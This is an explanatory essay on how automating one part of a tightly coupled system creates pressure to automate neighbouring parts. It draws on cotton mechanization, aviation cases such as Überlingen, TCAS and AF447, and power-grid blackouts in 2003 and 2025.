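# How automating one part of a tightly coupled system creates pressure to automate the parts around it

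## What is being asked, and the ideas needed to answer it

Automating a task means giving a machine work that a person used to do. An airline, an electricity grid, a stock exchange or an office rarely automates everything at once. When it automates one part, work may reach the people who run the parts next to it faster than they can respond, or in larger amounts than they can handle. Many people expect that somebody will then have to automate those parts too, and the parts next to those, until few people remain in the chain. If they are right, a decision to keep people in charge of one step may not last once the step before it is automated.

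The standard historical example is English cotton, which the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg recounts in *The Direction of Technological Change* (1969). John Kay's flying shuttle let weavers work faster, which created a need for faster spinning. Inventors eventually produced spinning machines, which made so much yarn that weaving became the bottleneck, and the shortage of weaving capacity led to Edmund Cartwright's power loom. Rosenberg called such chains "compulsive sequences". An improvement in one part yields its full benefit only after somebody corrects the imbalance with the next part, so engineers keep turning their attention to that imbalance.

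The pressure to automate neighbouring steps acted slowly. *The Precocious Mechanization of a Global Industry* (O'Brien, 2019) dates the flying shuttle to 1733, and *After the great inventions* (Maw, 2021) dates James Hargreaves's spinning jenny to the mid-1760s. Cartwright began work on a power loom in 1784 and spent about £30,000 on it but never made it profitable, according to *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen, 2016). In 1803, seventy years after the shuttle, William Horrocks patented the first design to reach commercial use. Power looms then spread gradually. An 1823 account in the Modern History Sourcebook gives about 2,000 steam looms around Manchester in 1818 and at least 10,000 in Great Britain five years later.

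The link from weaving to spinning is also weaker than in the familiar story. Lancashire's cotton weavers made little use of the flying shuttle before the jenny appeared. Allen instead explains the spinning machines by the growth of the wool trade, which had raised the wages of women who spun, so that even a crude machine could cover its costs. The link from spinning back to weaving is stronger. Cheap machine-spun yarn raised the demand for weavers, and their earnings, from the 1780s. But for about thirty years, manufacturers met the shortage mainly by taking on more weavers. Britain had close to a quarter of a million of them at the peak, around 1810–20.

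Rosenberg warned that historical examples prove nothing on their own, and several of his show a neighbouring part changing without losing its operator. In 1900 Frederick Taylor and his associates exhibited cutting tools made of a new steel that could take heavy cuts at 80 to 100 feet per minute, when the previous limit was about 20. Existing lathes could not stand the strain, so makers redesigned them with heavier beds, stronger drives, and gears that the operator changed by shifting a lever. The redesign changed almost everything about the lathe, but a person still ran it. Pressure to change a neighbouring part therefore does not have to include pressure to remove its operator.

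The historian Thomas Hughes used the term "reverse salient" for a part of a system that lags behind the rest and holds back the whole. In *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, Hughes (1991) gives the example of the magnetic compass on ships, which iron hulls and electric motors disturbed until Elmer Sperry and other inventors replaced it with the gyrocompass.

### Components, autonomy and coupling

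A component, or subsystem, is a part of a larger system, such as an autopilot or a team of three people who check invoices. It has its own inputs, outputs and decisions. A component has autonomy to the extent that it can decide and act without a person approving each action. Textile machines had almost no autonomy, which limits how far the cotton story applies to software that chooses what to do next.

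Autonomy comes in degrees. *A Mature Role for Automation*, an essay on running large websites, reproduces a ten-step scale that the engineers Sheridan and Verplank drew up in 1978. At step five, the computer carries out its suggestion only if a person approves. At step six, the person has a limited time to veto it, and at step ten, the computer acts without any human involvement. A person is "in the loop" if they must approve each action, and "on the loop" if they watch and can intervene.

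How much one component's autonomy affects its neighbours depends on how they are linked. The sociologist Charles Perrow, in *Accidents, Normal*, distinguishes tight from loose coupling. In a tightly coupled system, the process cannot wait, the steps come in a fixed order, there is only one way to reach the goal, and there is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff. His example is a dam, where nobody can isolate the failure of one component, so it causes others to fail. A university is loosely coupled because another teacher can stand in for an absent one, students can take many courses in a different order, and a dean can delay or retract a bad decision.

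How tightly a system is coupled depends partly on its design. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that Perrow is too pessimistic about tightly coupled systems, because engineers can often loosen them. Its best example is air traffic control. The designers divided the sky into sectors with carefully controlled hand-overs, and controllers keep aircraft far enough apart that they have time to think and correct a mistake before it does harm. Loosening a system this way reduces its output, though, and Perrow points out that owners often choose tight coupling to get the most output from their equipment.

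Cotton spinning and weaving were loosely coupled. Yarn can be stored, so a spinner with too much could keep it and a weaver with too little could wait. This is probably part of why the imbalance between them took decades to work through. It reached people as a change in prices and wages, and they had time to respond. In a system that can't store what passes between its parts, the same imbalance could become an emergency.

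### Five routes from one component to the next

Sometimes the obstacle is a response-time gap, the difference between how soon a component must respond and how soon a person can. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that an industrial plant needs a reliable automatic response, whatever the cost, if a failure can develop within a few seconds and without warning, as it can in a pressurised-water nuclear reactor. If engineers cannot supply one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued, they should not build the plant. More staff would not help, because adding operators does not shorten the time a person needs to react.

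A capacity gap, by contrast, is the difference between how much work arrives at a human step and how much the people there can handle. Suppose a reviewer spends 10 minutes on each item and clears 48 in an eight-hour day. Automating the previous step then raises arrivals to 120 items a day. The reviewer can either spend 4 minutes on each item or keep to 10 minutes and leave 72 (60%) unread. If the unread items are kept for later, the queue grows by 72 a day and reaches 360 after a five-day week, which is seven and a half days' work.

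The manager does not yet need an automatic reviewer. Two and a half reviewers could do the 20 hours of reading that the 120 items need. The manager could also limit the machine upstream to 48 items a day, or automate part of the review by having a program accept the 72 least risky items and send the reviewer the rest. Growth makes capacity gaps hard to tolerate. If the volume doubles again, the number of reviewers has to double too, and at some point they cost more than the automated step saves.

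A third source of pressure to automate is the time and effort it takes to pass work between a machine and a person, including checking the work. Bainbridge cites a study by A. R. Ephrath in which a system performed worse when operators had a computer to help them, because they made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. A manager who sees such a result can remove the computer or the check, but only removing the check spreads automation.

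Competitive pressure is the loss an organization suffers when it keeps a slower human step after its rivals drop theirs. Even if the person does the job well, on time and with no backlog, a firm can still lose customers or an army its advantage. Perrow saw something similar in privately run risky systems, where competition pushes owners to run them "hotter, faster, bigger". Unlike a gap between two components, this pressure comes from outside the system, and the people inside cannot remove it by adding slack, which makes it worse.

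The last route is a rule from a regulator, an insurer or a large customer, who can require an automatic check regardless of what the people working beside it can do. Rule-makers often have a response-time or capacity gap in mind, so we can learn more about how automation spreads from the reasons for a rule than from the fact that it was adopted.

### Must it spread, does it pay, or is there a common cause?

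People who say that automating one component leads to automating the next may mean different things. They may mean that the next component must be automated, because the system fails or becomes dangerous with a person in that place. They may mean only that automating it is worthwhile. Or they may have noticed two components being automated at about the same time and inferred that automating one led to automating the other, when a third thing, such as cheap computing, made both worth automating.

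The claim of necessity is the easiest to test, because a single good counterexample defeats it. If somebody runs the same system at the same speed with a person at that step, and it works, then automation was not necessary there. The claim also fails if more staff, a slower pace or a little slack would have solved the problem and people would have accepted that solution. The claim can hold for a response-time gap in a tightly coupled system, but it usually fails for a capacity gap, at least until the volume exceeds what any plausible hiring could handle.

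If automation spreads because it is profitable, adoption should depend on prices, and in cotton it did. Horrocks's loom made an effective 35 passes of the shuttle per minute, against 65 for a good hand weaver, but it still sold. Factories could run it for 12 to 14 hours a day and staff it with women, whom they paid less than hand weavers earned. Allen calculates that such a loom, used with a machine for preparing the yarn, needed about 38 passes a minute to return 15% on the investment. If weavers had earned only a building labourer's wage, it would have needed about 64, a speed that loom-makers did not reach until 1822. On these figures, the boom that machine spinning created for weavers brought their replacement forward by perhaps two decades. The figures come from a model, but the 38 passes it predicts are close to the 35 that Horrocks's loom achieved.

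By the 1840s the power loom had driven Britain's cotton hand weavers out of business. The same loom could weave linen with only minor changes, and Ulster's manufacturers could have bought it, but their weavers kept working by hand because wages were low. Wages rose after the Famine, and power weaving spread rapidly in the 1850s. Allen treats this as a natural experiment. It is a single case, and the Famine changed a good deal in Ireland besides wages, but it is strong evidence against the idea that the existence of a suitable machine is enough to bring about automation.

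A common cause is harder to rule out. If people automated the neighbouring component at about the same date in places where the first component stayed manual, the first component probably had little to do with it. The order of events and the reasons people gave at the time also help. Rosenberg's own history contains such a rival cause. Richard Roberts invented the self-acting mule, an automatic spinning machine, in 1825, after Manchester manufacturers facing a strike by their skilled spinners appealed to him for help. An imbalance between spinning and weaving plays no part in that account. Employers wanted to replace workers who could strike, and that motive can lead them to automate any number of adjacent steps without one step affecting another.

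The strength of the claim can also change over time in the same system, because automation that was optional can become necessary. Owners may automate a neighbouring step only because it saves money, then remove the stocks, pauses and spare staff that were needed only when a person did the work. After that, the system may no longer be able to run with a person at that step.

### What happens to the people who remain

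So far the human side of each gap has looked fixed, whether measured in seconds to react or items handled in a day. Bainbridge's paper gives reasons to doubt this. It examines the operator's role in an automated plant, starting from the point that designers who think people are unreliable automate whatever they can. This leaves the operator with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that the designers could not work out how to automate, mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

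Experiments on vigilance have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, and somebody must then notice when the alarm is faulty, for which Bainbridge suggests, if necessary, "alarms on alarms". Automation thus spreads to the neighbouring task of monitoring because that task is too boring for people to do well. This finding applies to quiet control rooms, whereas a reviewer with 120 items in the queue has too much to attend to.

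The operator also cannot check the computer's decisions as it makes them if it makes them faster and from more information than a person can use. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge saw a contradiction in installing a computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task, and then asking a human to judge the computer.

Taking over is worse, because operators must do it at the hardest moments and automation has removed the practice that would prepare them. Manual skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent months watching may make the process oscillate when he takes the controls. Something has probably already gone wrong, so he needs to take unusual actions and needs more skill than on an ordinary day. He also lacks a current picture of the plant. Operators who ran a process by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before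 their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but someone who must act at once doesn't have that time. Automating one component can therefore widen the response-time gap at the next, and poor human performance there can later become a reason to automate that one too.

Bainbridge suspected that the plants of her day relied on skills their operators had gained by running them by hand, which later operators would not have. She suggested that operators take manual control for part of every shift or, if that was not possible, practise regularly on a simulator, although a simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. The most reliable systems might need the most operator training, because their operators would step in so rarely. She concluded that where a person must follow the computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by methods and at a pace that the person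 can follow, even if that is not the most efficient way to run the plant.

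## Aircraft: flight control, altitude-keeping and collision avoidance

An aircraft in flight cannot stop while somebody thinks, so if a response-time gap forces automation anywhere, it should do so here. It does in one kind of aircraft, but the record elsewhere in aviation is more mixed. Regulators required some of the automation, manufacturers added some because pilots were following a machine's instructions badly, and large airliners still fly with two pilots.

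### Aircraft that no pilot can hold steady

Most aircraft are naturally stable. If a gust lifts the nose, the air pushing on the tail brings it down again, so the pilot can safely look at a chart for a few seconds. This stability adds drag because, as NASA's *X-29 Advanced Technology Demonstrator Aircraft* (2021) explains, the tail in a conventional layout presses down to balance the lift of the wing. Giving up natural stability can remove some of that drag and let the aircraft turn more sharply, but when a gust lifts the nose, it then keeps rising faster and faster unless something corrects it. General Dynamics accepted a little of this instability in the F-16 fighter, which first flew in 1974, and put a computer between the pilot's stick and the control surfaces, an arrangement called fly-by-wire. The X-29, a research aircraft with forward-swept wings that flew from 1984 to 1992, was much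 more unstable.

Gera (1986), in *Dynamics and Controls Flight Testing of the X-29A Airplane*, gives a doubling time of 0.14 seconds for disturbances to the X-29 at the speed and height where the air pressed on it hardest. Even a quick pilot might need 0.3 seconds to notice the nose moving and start to push the stick. By then the disturbance would be 2^(0.3/0.14), or about 4.4, times its original size, and the pilot's correction would suit the smaller movement of 0.3 seconds earlier. After a full second the disturbance would be about 140 times its original size, if the aircraft had not already broken up. The flight computers sent up to 40 commands a second, and at that rate the disturbance could grow by only about 13% between commands.

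Engineers measure this kind of instability by how far the centre of gravity lies behind the position that would make the aircraft neither stable nor unstable. They express that distance as a percentage of the wing's front-to-back length. Gera puts the figure at 8% for a test version of the F-16 and nearly 40% for the X-29.

The X-29's designers used other computers, not the pilot, as the backup for its flight computers. The aircraft had three digital computers, each with an analogue backup. If one digital computer failed, the other two carried on, and if two failed, the system switched to the analogue set. Christian Gelzer, a NASA historian, told CNN that the engineers expected the aircraft to break up before the pilot could eject if all three computers failed together.

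Automation was clearly necessary here, since neither more staff nor better training could have done the computers' job. But the computers became indispensable only after designers gave up stability, which they did because computers could control an unstable aircraft. The benefit was also uncertain when they made that choice. According to NASA, the X-29 did not show the overall reduction in drag that earlier studies had suggested, although it handled very well with its nose at steep angles to the airflow.

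Automation kept the X-29 steady but did not spread to deciding where the aircraft should go. Pilots flew it on 422 research missions, using the stick to command a movement while the computers worked out how to move the control surfaces. Gera reports that pilots found the aircraft easy to handle near the runway, but disliked having to push the stick forward to stop it floating when they began to level out for landing a little too early. Pilots could steer the aircraft because steering happens over seconds, whereas the corrections that kept it from breaking up had to be made within hundredths of a second.

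### Automatic altitude-keeping by rule

Air traffic controllers keep cruising aircraft apart partly by assigning them different heights. For decades the gap above 29,000 feet was 2,000 feet. Altimeters measure air pressure, which changes less per foot at greater heights, so the same instrument error means a larger error in height. Better instruments let regulators halve the gap to 1,000 feet between 29,000 and 41,000 feet, starting over the North Atlantic in 1997, then in Europe in 2002 and the United States in 2005. This change, known as reduced vertical separation, increased the number of cruising levels in that band from seven to thirteen and let more aircraft fly at the heights where they burn least fuel.

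An aircraft needs approval to use this airspace. The conditions include two independent systems for measuring altitude, an alarm that sounds if the aircraft leaves its assigned height, and an automatic system that can hold that height to within about 65 feet in smooth air.

A careful pilot can react fast enough to maintain a 1,000-foot vertical gap between aircraft, and can hold a height to within 100 feet by hand. It is harder to do this for seven hours on thousands of flights while keeping fatal accidents from height errors within the planners' limit of 2.5 per billion flight hours. At that level, a rare lapse matters more than average skill, and people are poor at watching an altimeter needle that hardly moves.

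The rule made a common practice compulsory, since most airliners already had autopilots that could hold a height. The burden fell on the owners of older aircraft, who had to re-equip them or generally stay below 29,000 feet. If the automatic system fails in flight, the crew tells the controller, who restores a 2,000-foot gap around that aircraft or moves it out of the airspace. A pilot can therefore still hold height manually when other aircraft are kept farther away, but the closer spacing requires automation. Airlines and regulators wanted that spacing because it let them fit more aircraft into the sky.

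Accurate height-keeping also makes it more dangerous for a controller to put two aircraft at the same level by mistake. When aircraft held their heights less accurately, the two might still have missed each other vertically. Now they are likely to arrive at almost exactly the same height.

### The collision over Überlingen

The last protection against such a mistake is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), a device on board each aircraft that picks up signals from nearby aircraft and recalculates every second how long remains until their closest approach. At cruising height it announces "traffic" when 48 seconds remain. If the danger persists, it gives the pilots an order, called a resolution advisory, when 35 seconds remain. Two aircraft with TCAS coordinate their orders so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. In 2002 pilots had to carry out the order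 by hand, and under the training guidance they were expected to respond within five seconds.

The United States made TCAS compulsory on airliners with more than 30 seats at the end of 1993, after a series of collisions and near misses. Europe phased in a similar requirement from 2000. Regulators were responding to accidents, and there is no sign that automation elsewhere in the cockpit had left pilots or controllers unable to keep up.

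On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft with TCAS and approval for reduced separation were approaching each other at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. One was a Boeing 757 carrying freight from Bergamo to Brussels, and the other was a Tupolev 154 carrying 60 passengers from Moscow to Barcelona. The control centre in Zurich was responsible for both. The German air accident bureau's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004) reconstructs what happened from flight recorders, radar and interviews.

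Two controllers had the night shift there. At about 21:15 UTC one of them went off to rest, a habit that management had tolerated for years. The remaining controller didn't know that technicians working on the equipment had put the radar into a reduced mode without its visual conflict warning. At 21:23 the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres went down. The Boeing reached 36,000 feet at 21:29:50, and the Tupolev called in at the same height 21 seconds later. By then a delayed Airbus was heading for nearby Friedrichshafen. The controller had to guide it on a second screen and a second radio frequency, and he couldn't ring the airport because the backup telephone had a fault.

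At 21:33:24 a conflict warning went off at the German control centre in Karlsruhe. Controllers there tried to telephone Zurich eleven times but could not get through. The Tupolev's crew had already seen the other aircraft on their TCAS display and were discussing it. The BFU concluded that if the visual warning had been working, the Zurich controller would have had about two and a half minutes, enough to separate the aircraft with an ordinary instruction before TCAS became involved.

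The last 50 seconds went as follows.

| Seconds left | Zurich controller | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | | TCAS announces traffic | TCAS announces traffic |
| 43 | Begins telling the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet | | |
| 36 | | Crew starts down; TCAS order: climb | TCAS order: descend; the captain complies about two seconds later |
| 33 | | A copilot points out the climb order; the instructor in command answers that the controller is guiding them down | |
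| 29 | Repeats the instruction, then reports the other aircraft on the wrong side | Crew acknowledges and keeps descending | |
| 22 | | | TCAS order: descend faster |
| 13 | Misses the Boeing's call while dealing with the Airbus | | Crew reports a "TCAS descent" |
| 8 | | TCAS order: climb faster; crew keeps descending | |
| 0 | | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

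Either the controller's instruction or the TCAS orders would probably have prevented the collision without the other. The BFU judged that the controller's late instruction would have done so if TCAS had not reacted. Switzerland, in a statement appended to the BFU's *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata*, cited a simulation in which the first TCAS orders kept the aircraft safely apart, provided both crews followed them accurately. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. TCAS could reverse its orders if a crew did the opposite, but only under conditions that two aircraft descending together did not meet.

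Russia objected that the Tupolev's crew could not have obeyed TCAS's order to climb, because the controller had told them of traffic above them when they were already at 35,500 feet. This is a fair account of how the order may have looked to the crew by then, but it doesn't explain why they didn't climb in the first seconds. By Russia's own timing, the controller mentioned the traffic 16 seconds after TCAS first issued the order.

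The rules gave the crew little help. A document from ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority" in resolving a conflict. The Tupolev's manual described obeying the controller as one of the most important ways to avoid a collision, and TCAS as an additional aid. ICAO also told controllers to handle aircraft with TCAS exactly as they handled those without it. TCAS orders did not appear on the controller's screen, so a controller could learn of one only if a pilot reported it. Regulators had added a fast automatic component but left the procedures around it much as they were, which worked only as long as the controller acted well before TCAS did.

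### Why the machine's order prevails

Three months after the collision, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS whatever the controller said. ICAO set out new wording to that effect in a conference paper, and the same rule now appears in European and British law. The British version, published by the CAA as *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires pilots to follow TCAS at once, even if it conflicts with air traffic control, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The ICAO paper also gives warnings of a stall, sudden wind changes or nearby ground priority over TCAS.

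The argument for the rule is partly that controllers and pilots have little time and incomplete information. With 35 seconds left, a controller may be looking at a radar picture several seconds old and cannot see what TCAS has ordered. At night, the pilots cannot judge the other aircraft's path by eye. The BFU accepted in principle that the pilot should have the final decision, but added that the pilot has "no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give." Each order also depends on the other crew obeying theirs, so a pilot who overrides TCAS for good reasons may fly into an aircraft whose crew followed it.

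Other aircraft have had near misses similar to the Überlingen collision. *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, on the pilot's website Code7700, cites a very similar one between two Japan Airlines aircraft in January 2001. The journalist David Learmount describes another, in which a Boeing 767's pilot followed a controller's instruction to climb despite a TCAS order to descend. The other aircraft was also climbing, on a TCAS order, and the two aircraft passed 400 feet apart in height.

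Although TCAS orders take priority over a controller's, controllers still separate the traffic on every flight where nothing goes wrong. The BFU asked for more staff in Zurich, with at least two controllers on active duty at all times and a third when the centre was also handling approaches to the small airports nearby. It also asked for a conflict alarm that sounds until someone acknowledges it, and a data link to show controllers the orders that TCAS has issued.

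### From obeying the order to automating it

Because pilots must obey TCAS orders, their remaining job is to carry out a manoeuvre they did not choose. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, calls their timely response the most important single factor in the system's performance. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* cites a 2021 study by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, in which crews followed only 58.7% of TCAS orders correctly. For orders to climb or descend, the figure was 33.7%. In most of the other cases, the crew responded but did not climb or descend as fast as the order required.

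FlightGlobal reported that before Airbus changed its cockpits, pilots had to disconnect the autopilot, turn to an instrument they seldom used and fly a delicate manoeuvre by hand, and they often overreacted. This hand-off was part of the trouble, so Airbus connected TCAS to the autopilot. When TCAS issues an order, the autopilot aims for a climb or descent rate just inside the permitted range, then returns to the original height once the conflict is over. Pilots can still disconnect it and fly the order themselves. In an Airbus analysis of more than 130,000 flights by its two newest long-haul types, the A350 and A380, crews left the autopilot on for 91% of orders.

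About 65% of the orders in the Eurocontrol study told crews to level off. Many such orders are unnecessary, because TCAS projects an aircraft's current path without accounting for the height at which the crew intends to stop. An aircraft climbing quickly towards its assigned level can therefore set off an alert with another flying safely 1,000 feet above that level. The usual advice, given in CAA's *GM7 SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, is for pilots to keep below 1,500 feet a minute over the last 1,000 feet when they know of traffic at the next level. Airbus later automated this as well, with a function that slows the approach to the assigned height when TCAS first announces traffic.

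Automating the response to collision-avoidance orders is the best example in aviation of automation spreading from one component to its neighbours. It spread because the automatic response performed better, not because it was strictly necessary. Airbus, which has an interest in selling the upgrade, was still urging airlines to adopt it around the start of 2022, when only slightly more than 30% of its A320-family and A330 aircraft had the automatic response switched on. Some of the others needed only to have it activated, but their crews still flew the orders by hand, less accurately.

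Automatic responses to orders from TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, could become necessary later. SESAR's *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA*, a 2011 modelling study for Europe's air traffic research programme, found that automatic responses improved safety significantly as long as they began within four seconds. It also simulated issuing the first TCAS order three seconds later, which is possible if the autopilot reacts in two seconds rather than the five that training guidance allows a pilot. The delay gave some conflicts time to resolve themselves and reduced disturbances to air traffic control in the simulations. If regulators adopted the later alerts, a crew flying by hand would start its manoeuvre with less time left than crews have today.

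In *Automatic Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto ACAS)*, the pilots' federation IFALPA insists that pilots must be able to fly the ordered maneuver by hand, using guidance on their displays. For that option to work, designers would have to time the alerts for the pilot's slower response and give up part of the benefit of the faster automatic one.

### When control comes back, and why two pilots remain

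Automation can also return a task to the crew without warning. On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers switched to a reduced mode without stall protection. The captain had left the cockpit to rest a few minutes earlier. One of the two copilots pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

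Unlike the X-29, an A330 in the reduced mode can be flown by hand. The speed readings returned within about a minute, and holding the aircraft's attitude and engine power would have kept it safe in the meantime. The crew had enough time to save the aircraft but did not understand what it was doing. France's accident bureau, the BEA, found in its 2012 report that the copilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude. The altitude rule probably contributed to this, because crews get very little practice at holding a height themselves in airspace that requires automatic height-keeping. Bainbridge had described the same loss of skill in industrial plants a quarter of a century earlier.

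In January 2013 the US aviation regulator urged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often, and later that year it ordered more simulator training in stalls. Both steps aimed to improve pilots' own flying, although the accident could also be read as a reason to automate the recovery.

Manufacturers have meanwhile explored flying with fewer pilots, either by having one pilot watch over the cruise while the other rests or by having a single pilot for the whole flight. EASA began studying both options in 2021 and commissioned research that included Rutten, Zon and Roelen's *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs* (2025). It paused the work in June 2025. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025) quotes the conclusion that, with current cockpits, equal safety between one pilot and two "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". This is weaker than a finding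 that one pilot is unsafe, but in aviation anyone who wants to remove a safeguard must show that removing it is safe.

The cockpits at Überlingen give some support to both sides. The Boeing's copilot had gone to the toilet about half a minute before TCAS issued its order. The captain, alone at the controls, began the descent almost immediately, but nobody told the controller until 23 seconds after the order, when the copilot was back. One person could fly the manoeuvre but was slow to do the other work it required. The Tupolev had five people in the cockpit, and one of them, a copilot with no duties on that flight, twice questioned the descent, which might have prevented the collision if the person in command had listened.

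EASA's conditions for reconsidering single-pilot operations show that much of the second pilot's job has little to do with handling the controls. According to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*, the agency wants cockpit systems that can manage workload, monitor the pilot's health, detect security threats and provide automatic backups. Several of these would be needed only because the second pilot had been removed, since two pilots already monitor each other. Airbus has accepted the findings and speaks of keeping a well-rested pilot in command, without explicitly promising to keep two. EASA has set no date for changing the rules and, according to AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns*, does not foresee single-pilot airliners in the next decade.

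## Power grids: protection, frequency and voltage control

The wires of an electricity grid store almost no energy, so power stations must match what customers use from moment to moment. This makes a grid tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. Engineers automated its fastest tasks generations ago, but people in control rooms still decide which power stations run. Grids are therefore a long-running test of whether automation has to keep spreading once part of a system acts faster than people can.

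### Four layers of control

The generators in conventional power stations spin in step, and their speed sets the grid's frequency, normally 50 hertz (Hz, or cycles per second) in Europe and 60 Hz in North America. When customers draw more power than the stations supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls across the whole grid. When customers draw less, the frequency rises.

Protective relays are the fastest layer of control. A relay measures the current and voltage on a line or machine and opens a circuit breaker when the readings indicate a short circuit. NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, reported in its January 2025 *Incident Review* that relays and breakers cleared six faults on one line in 42 to 66 milliseconds each, before a person could have noticed anything.

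Over the next few seconds, as the turbines slow, devices called governors let more steam or water into them. If the frequency keeps falling, relays disconnect blocks of customers at preset frequencies so that the rest keep their power. This automatic load shedding begins at 49 Hz in continental Europe.

Governors stop the fall but do not bring the frequency back to normal. A central computer does that over the following minutes by sending new output targets to selected power stations, a process called automatic generation control. As those stations change their output, the governors return to their starting positions, ready for the next disturbance. Human dispatchers then have minutes or hours to start another station, change exports or reroute power, which restores the room automatic generation control needs to adjust output.

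In timescale separation, machines make the decisions due in seconds, and people make those due in minutes or longer. Each fast layer steadies the system by using up a limited reserve, which the next layer refills. Dispatchers can therefore act far more slowly than disturbances develop, provided they refill the reserve before the next large disturbance.

### Why less spinning machinery demands faster automation

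When a power station fails, the remaining generators cover the shortfall for a moment by giving up some of the energy in their rotation, which slows them down. Engineers express this stored energy as an inertia constant, H, the number of seconds for which it could supply the machines' full rated output. The energy is then H × S at normal speed, where S is the machines' combined capacity. Because it varies with the square of the speed, a 1% drop in speed releases about 2% of it. That is where the 2 comes from in the formula for how fast the frequency starts to fall:

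initial rate of fall = f0 × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

Here f0 is the normal frequency and ΔP is the lost supply, in the same units as S. If a 50 Hz grid with H = 5 seconds loses supply equal to 10% of S, its frequency starts to fall at 50 × 0.1 / (2 × 5) = 0.5 Hz a second. At that rate, it takes 2 seconds to drop by 1 Hz, to the level where European load shedding starts. With H = 2 seconds, the rate is 1.25 Hz a second and the same drop takes 0.8 seconds.

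Wind turbines, solar panels and batteries lower H because they connect through inverters, which convert their output to alternating current electronically and have no heavy rotor spinning in step with the grid. As they replace conventional power stations, the automatic response has to start sooner, so fast automation, such as a battery, replaces slower automation, such as a steam valve. This does not take decisions away from dispatchers, because they could not have acted within 2 seconds either.

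Operators can also slow the fall in frequency without faster devices by keeping some conventional machines running, installing heavy rotors that generate no power, or limiting how much supply a single failure can remove. In the example with H = 2 seconds, limiting the largest possible loss to 4% of S brings the rate back to 0.5 Hz a second. These measures all cost money, so the choice between them and faster automation depends partly on price.

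The calculation describes only the first instant. It leaves out the response of governors and batteries, and the drop in power that many motors draw as they slow. It assumes that the frequency is the same everywhere and that the failed station's rotor made no difference to H. It also leaves out voltage, which mattered more in Spain.

### An hour for people, then a few minutes for machines: August 2003

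On 14 August 2003 a blackout cut power to an estimated 50 million people in the United States and Ontario and interrupted 61,800 megawatts (MW) of demand, according to the official *Interim Report* (2003). The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the blackout's start to northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the network.

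The alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room stopped working at 14:14, and the operators did not know for more than an hour. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three major lines around Cleveland sagged into trees and disconnected, although all three were carrying less than their rated limits. Their load moved to smaller lines, which then began to fail. Neighbouring utilities telephoned about signs of trouble, but the operators, whose screens still looked normal, did not act.

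At 16:05:57 a relay disconnected another major line, Sammis–Star. The line had no short circuit, but heavy current and low voltage had brought the relay's readings within the range at which it was set to act. Power surged onto other routes, more relays tripped, and by 16:13 most of the affected area was dark and more than 500 generating units had shut down.

The operators had an hour between the failure of the first line and that of Sammis–Star, followed by about seven minutes in which no control room could have kept up. But the task force judged that by 15:46, when people had begun to understand the danger, only cutting off at least 1,500 MW of customer demand around Cleveland and Akron might have prevented the blackout, and that even this might have been too late.

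NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributes the blackout to decisions, actions and failures to act by the people and organisations involved, and calls these causes preventable. Automatic load shedding when the voltage fell might have helped, but so might a working alarm and trimmed trees. NERC required FirstEnergy to be able to cut 1,500 MW of load around Cleveland and Akron within ten minutes of an order, but did not specify whether people or machines would do it. Ten minutes is long enough for a person who knows what is happening, so an alarm to warn operators that their alarms had failed, as Bainbridge advised, would have helped more that afternoon than a faster response.

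### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

On 28 April 2025, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), published by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, calls it the first European blackout caused by excessive voltage.

Voltage depends heavily on reactive power, which moves back and forth between the grid and the equipment connected to it without doing useful work. Equipment lowers the voltage nearby when it absorbs reactive power and raises it when it produces reactive power. A heavily loaded transmission line absorbs reactive power, and a lightly loaded one produces it. Unlike frequency, voltage has to be controlled close to where the problem is.

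*Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) describes several ways Spain could control voltage. Conventional generators have automatic regulators that adjust their reactive power smoothly and continuously, but only ten conventional plants were doing this on the day of the blackout, few of them in the south. Some transformers adjust themselves after a built-in delay. Operators had to manually connect and disconnect shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power. Most wind and solar plants kept their reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. When such a plant reduced its output, it also absorbed less reactive power, and the voltage rose.

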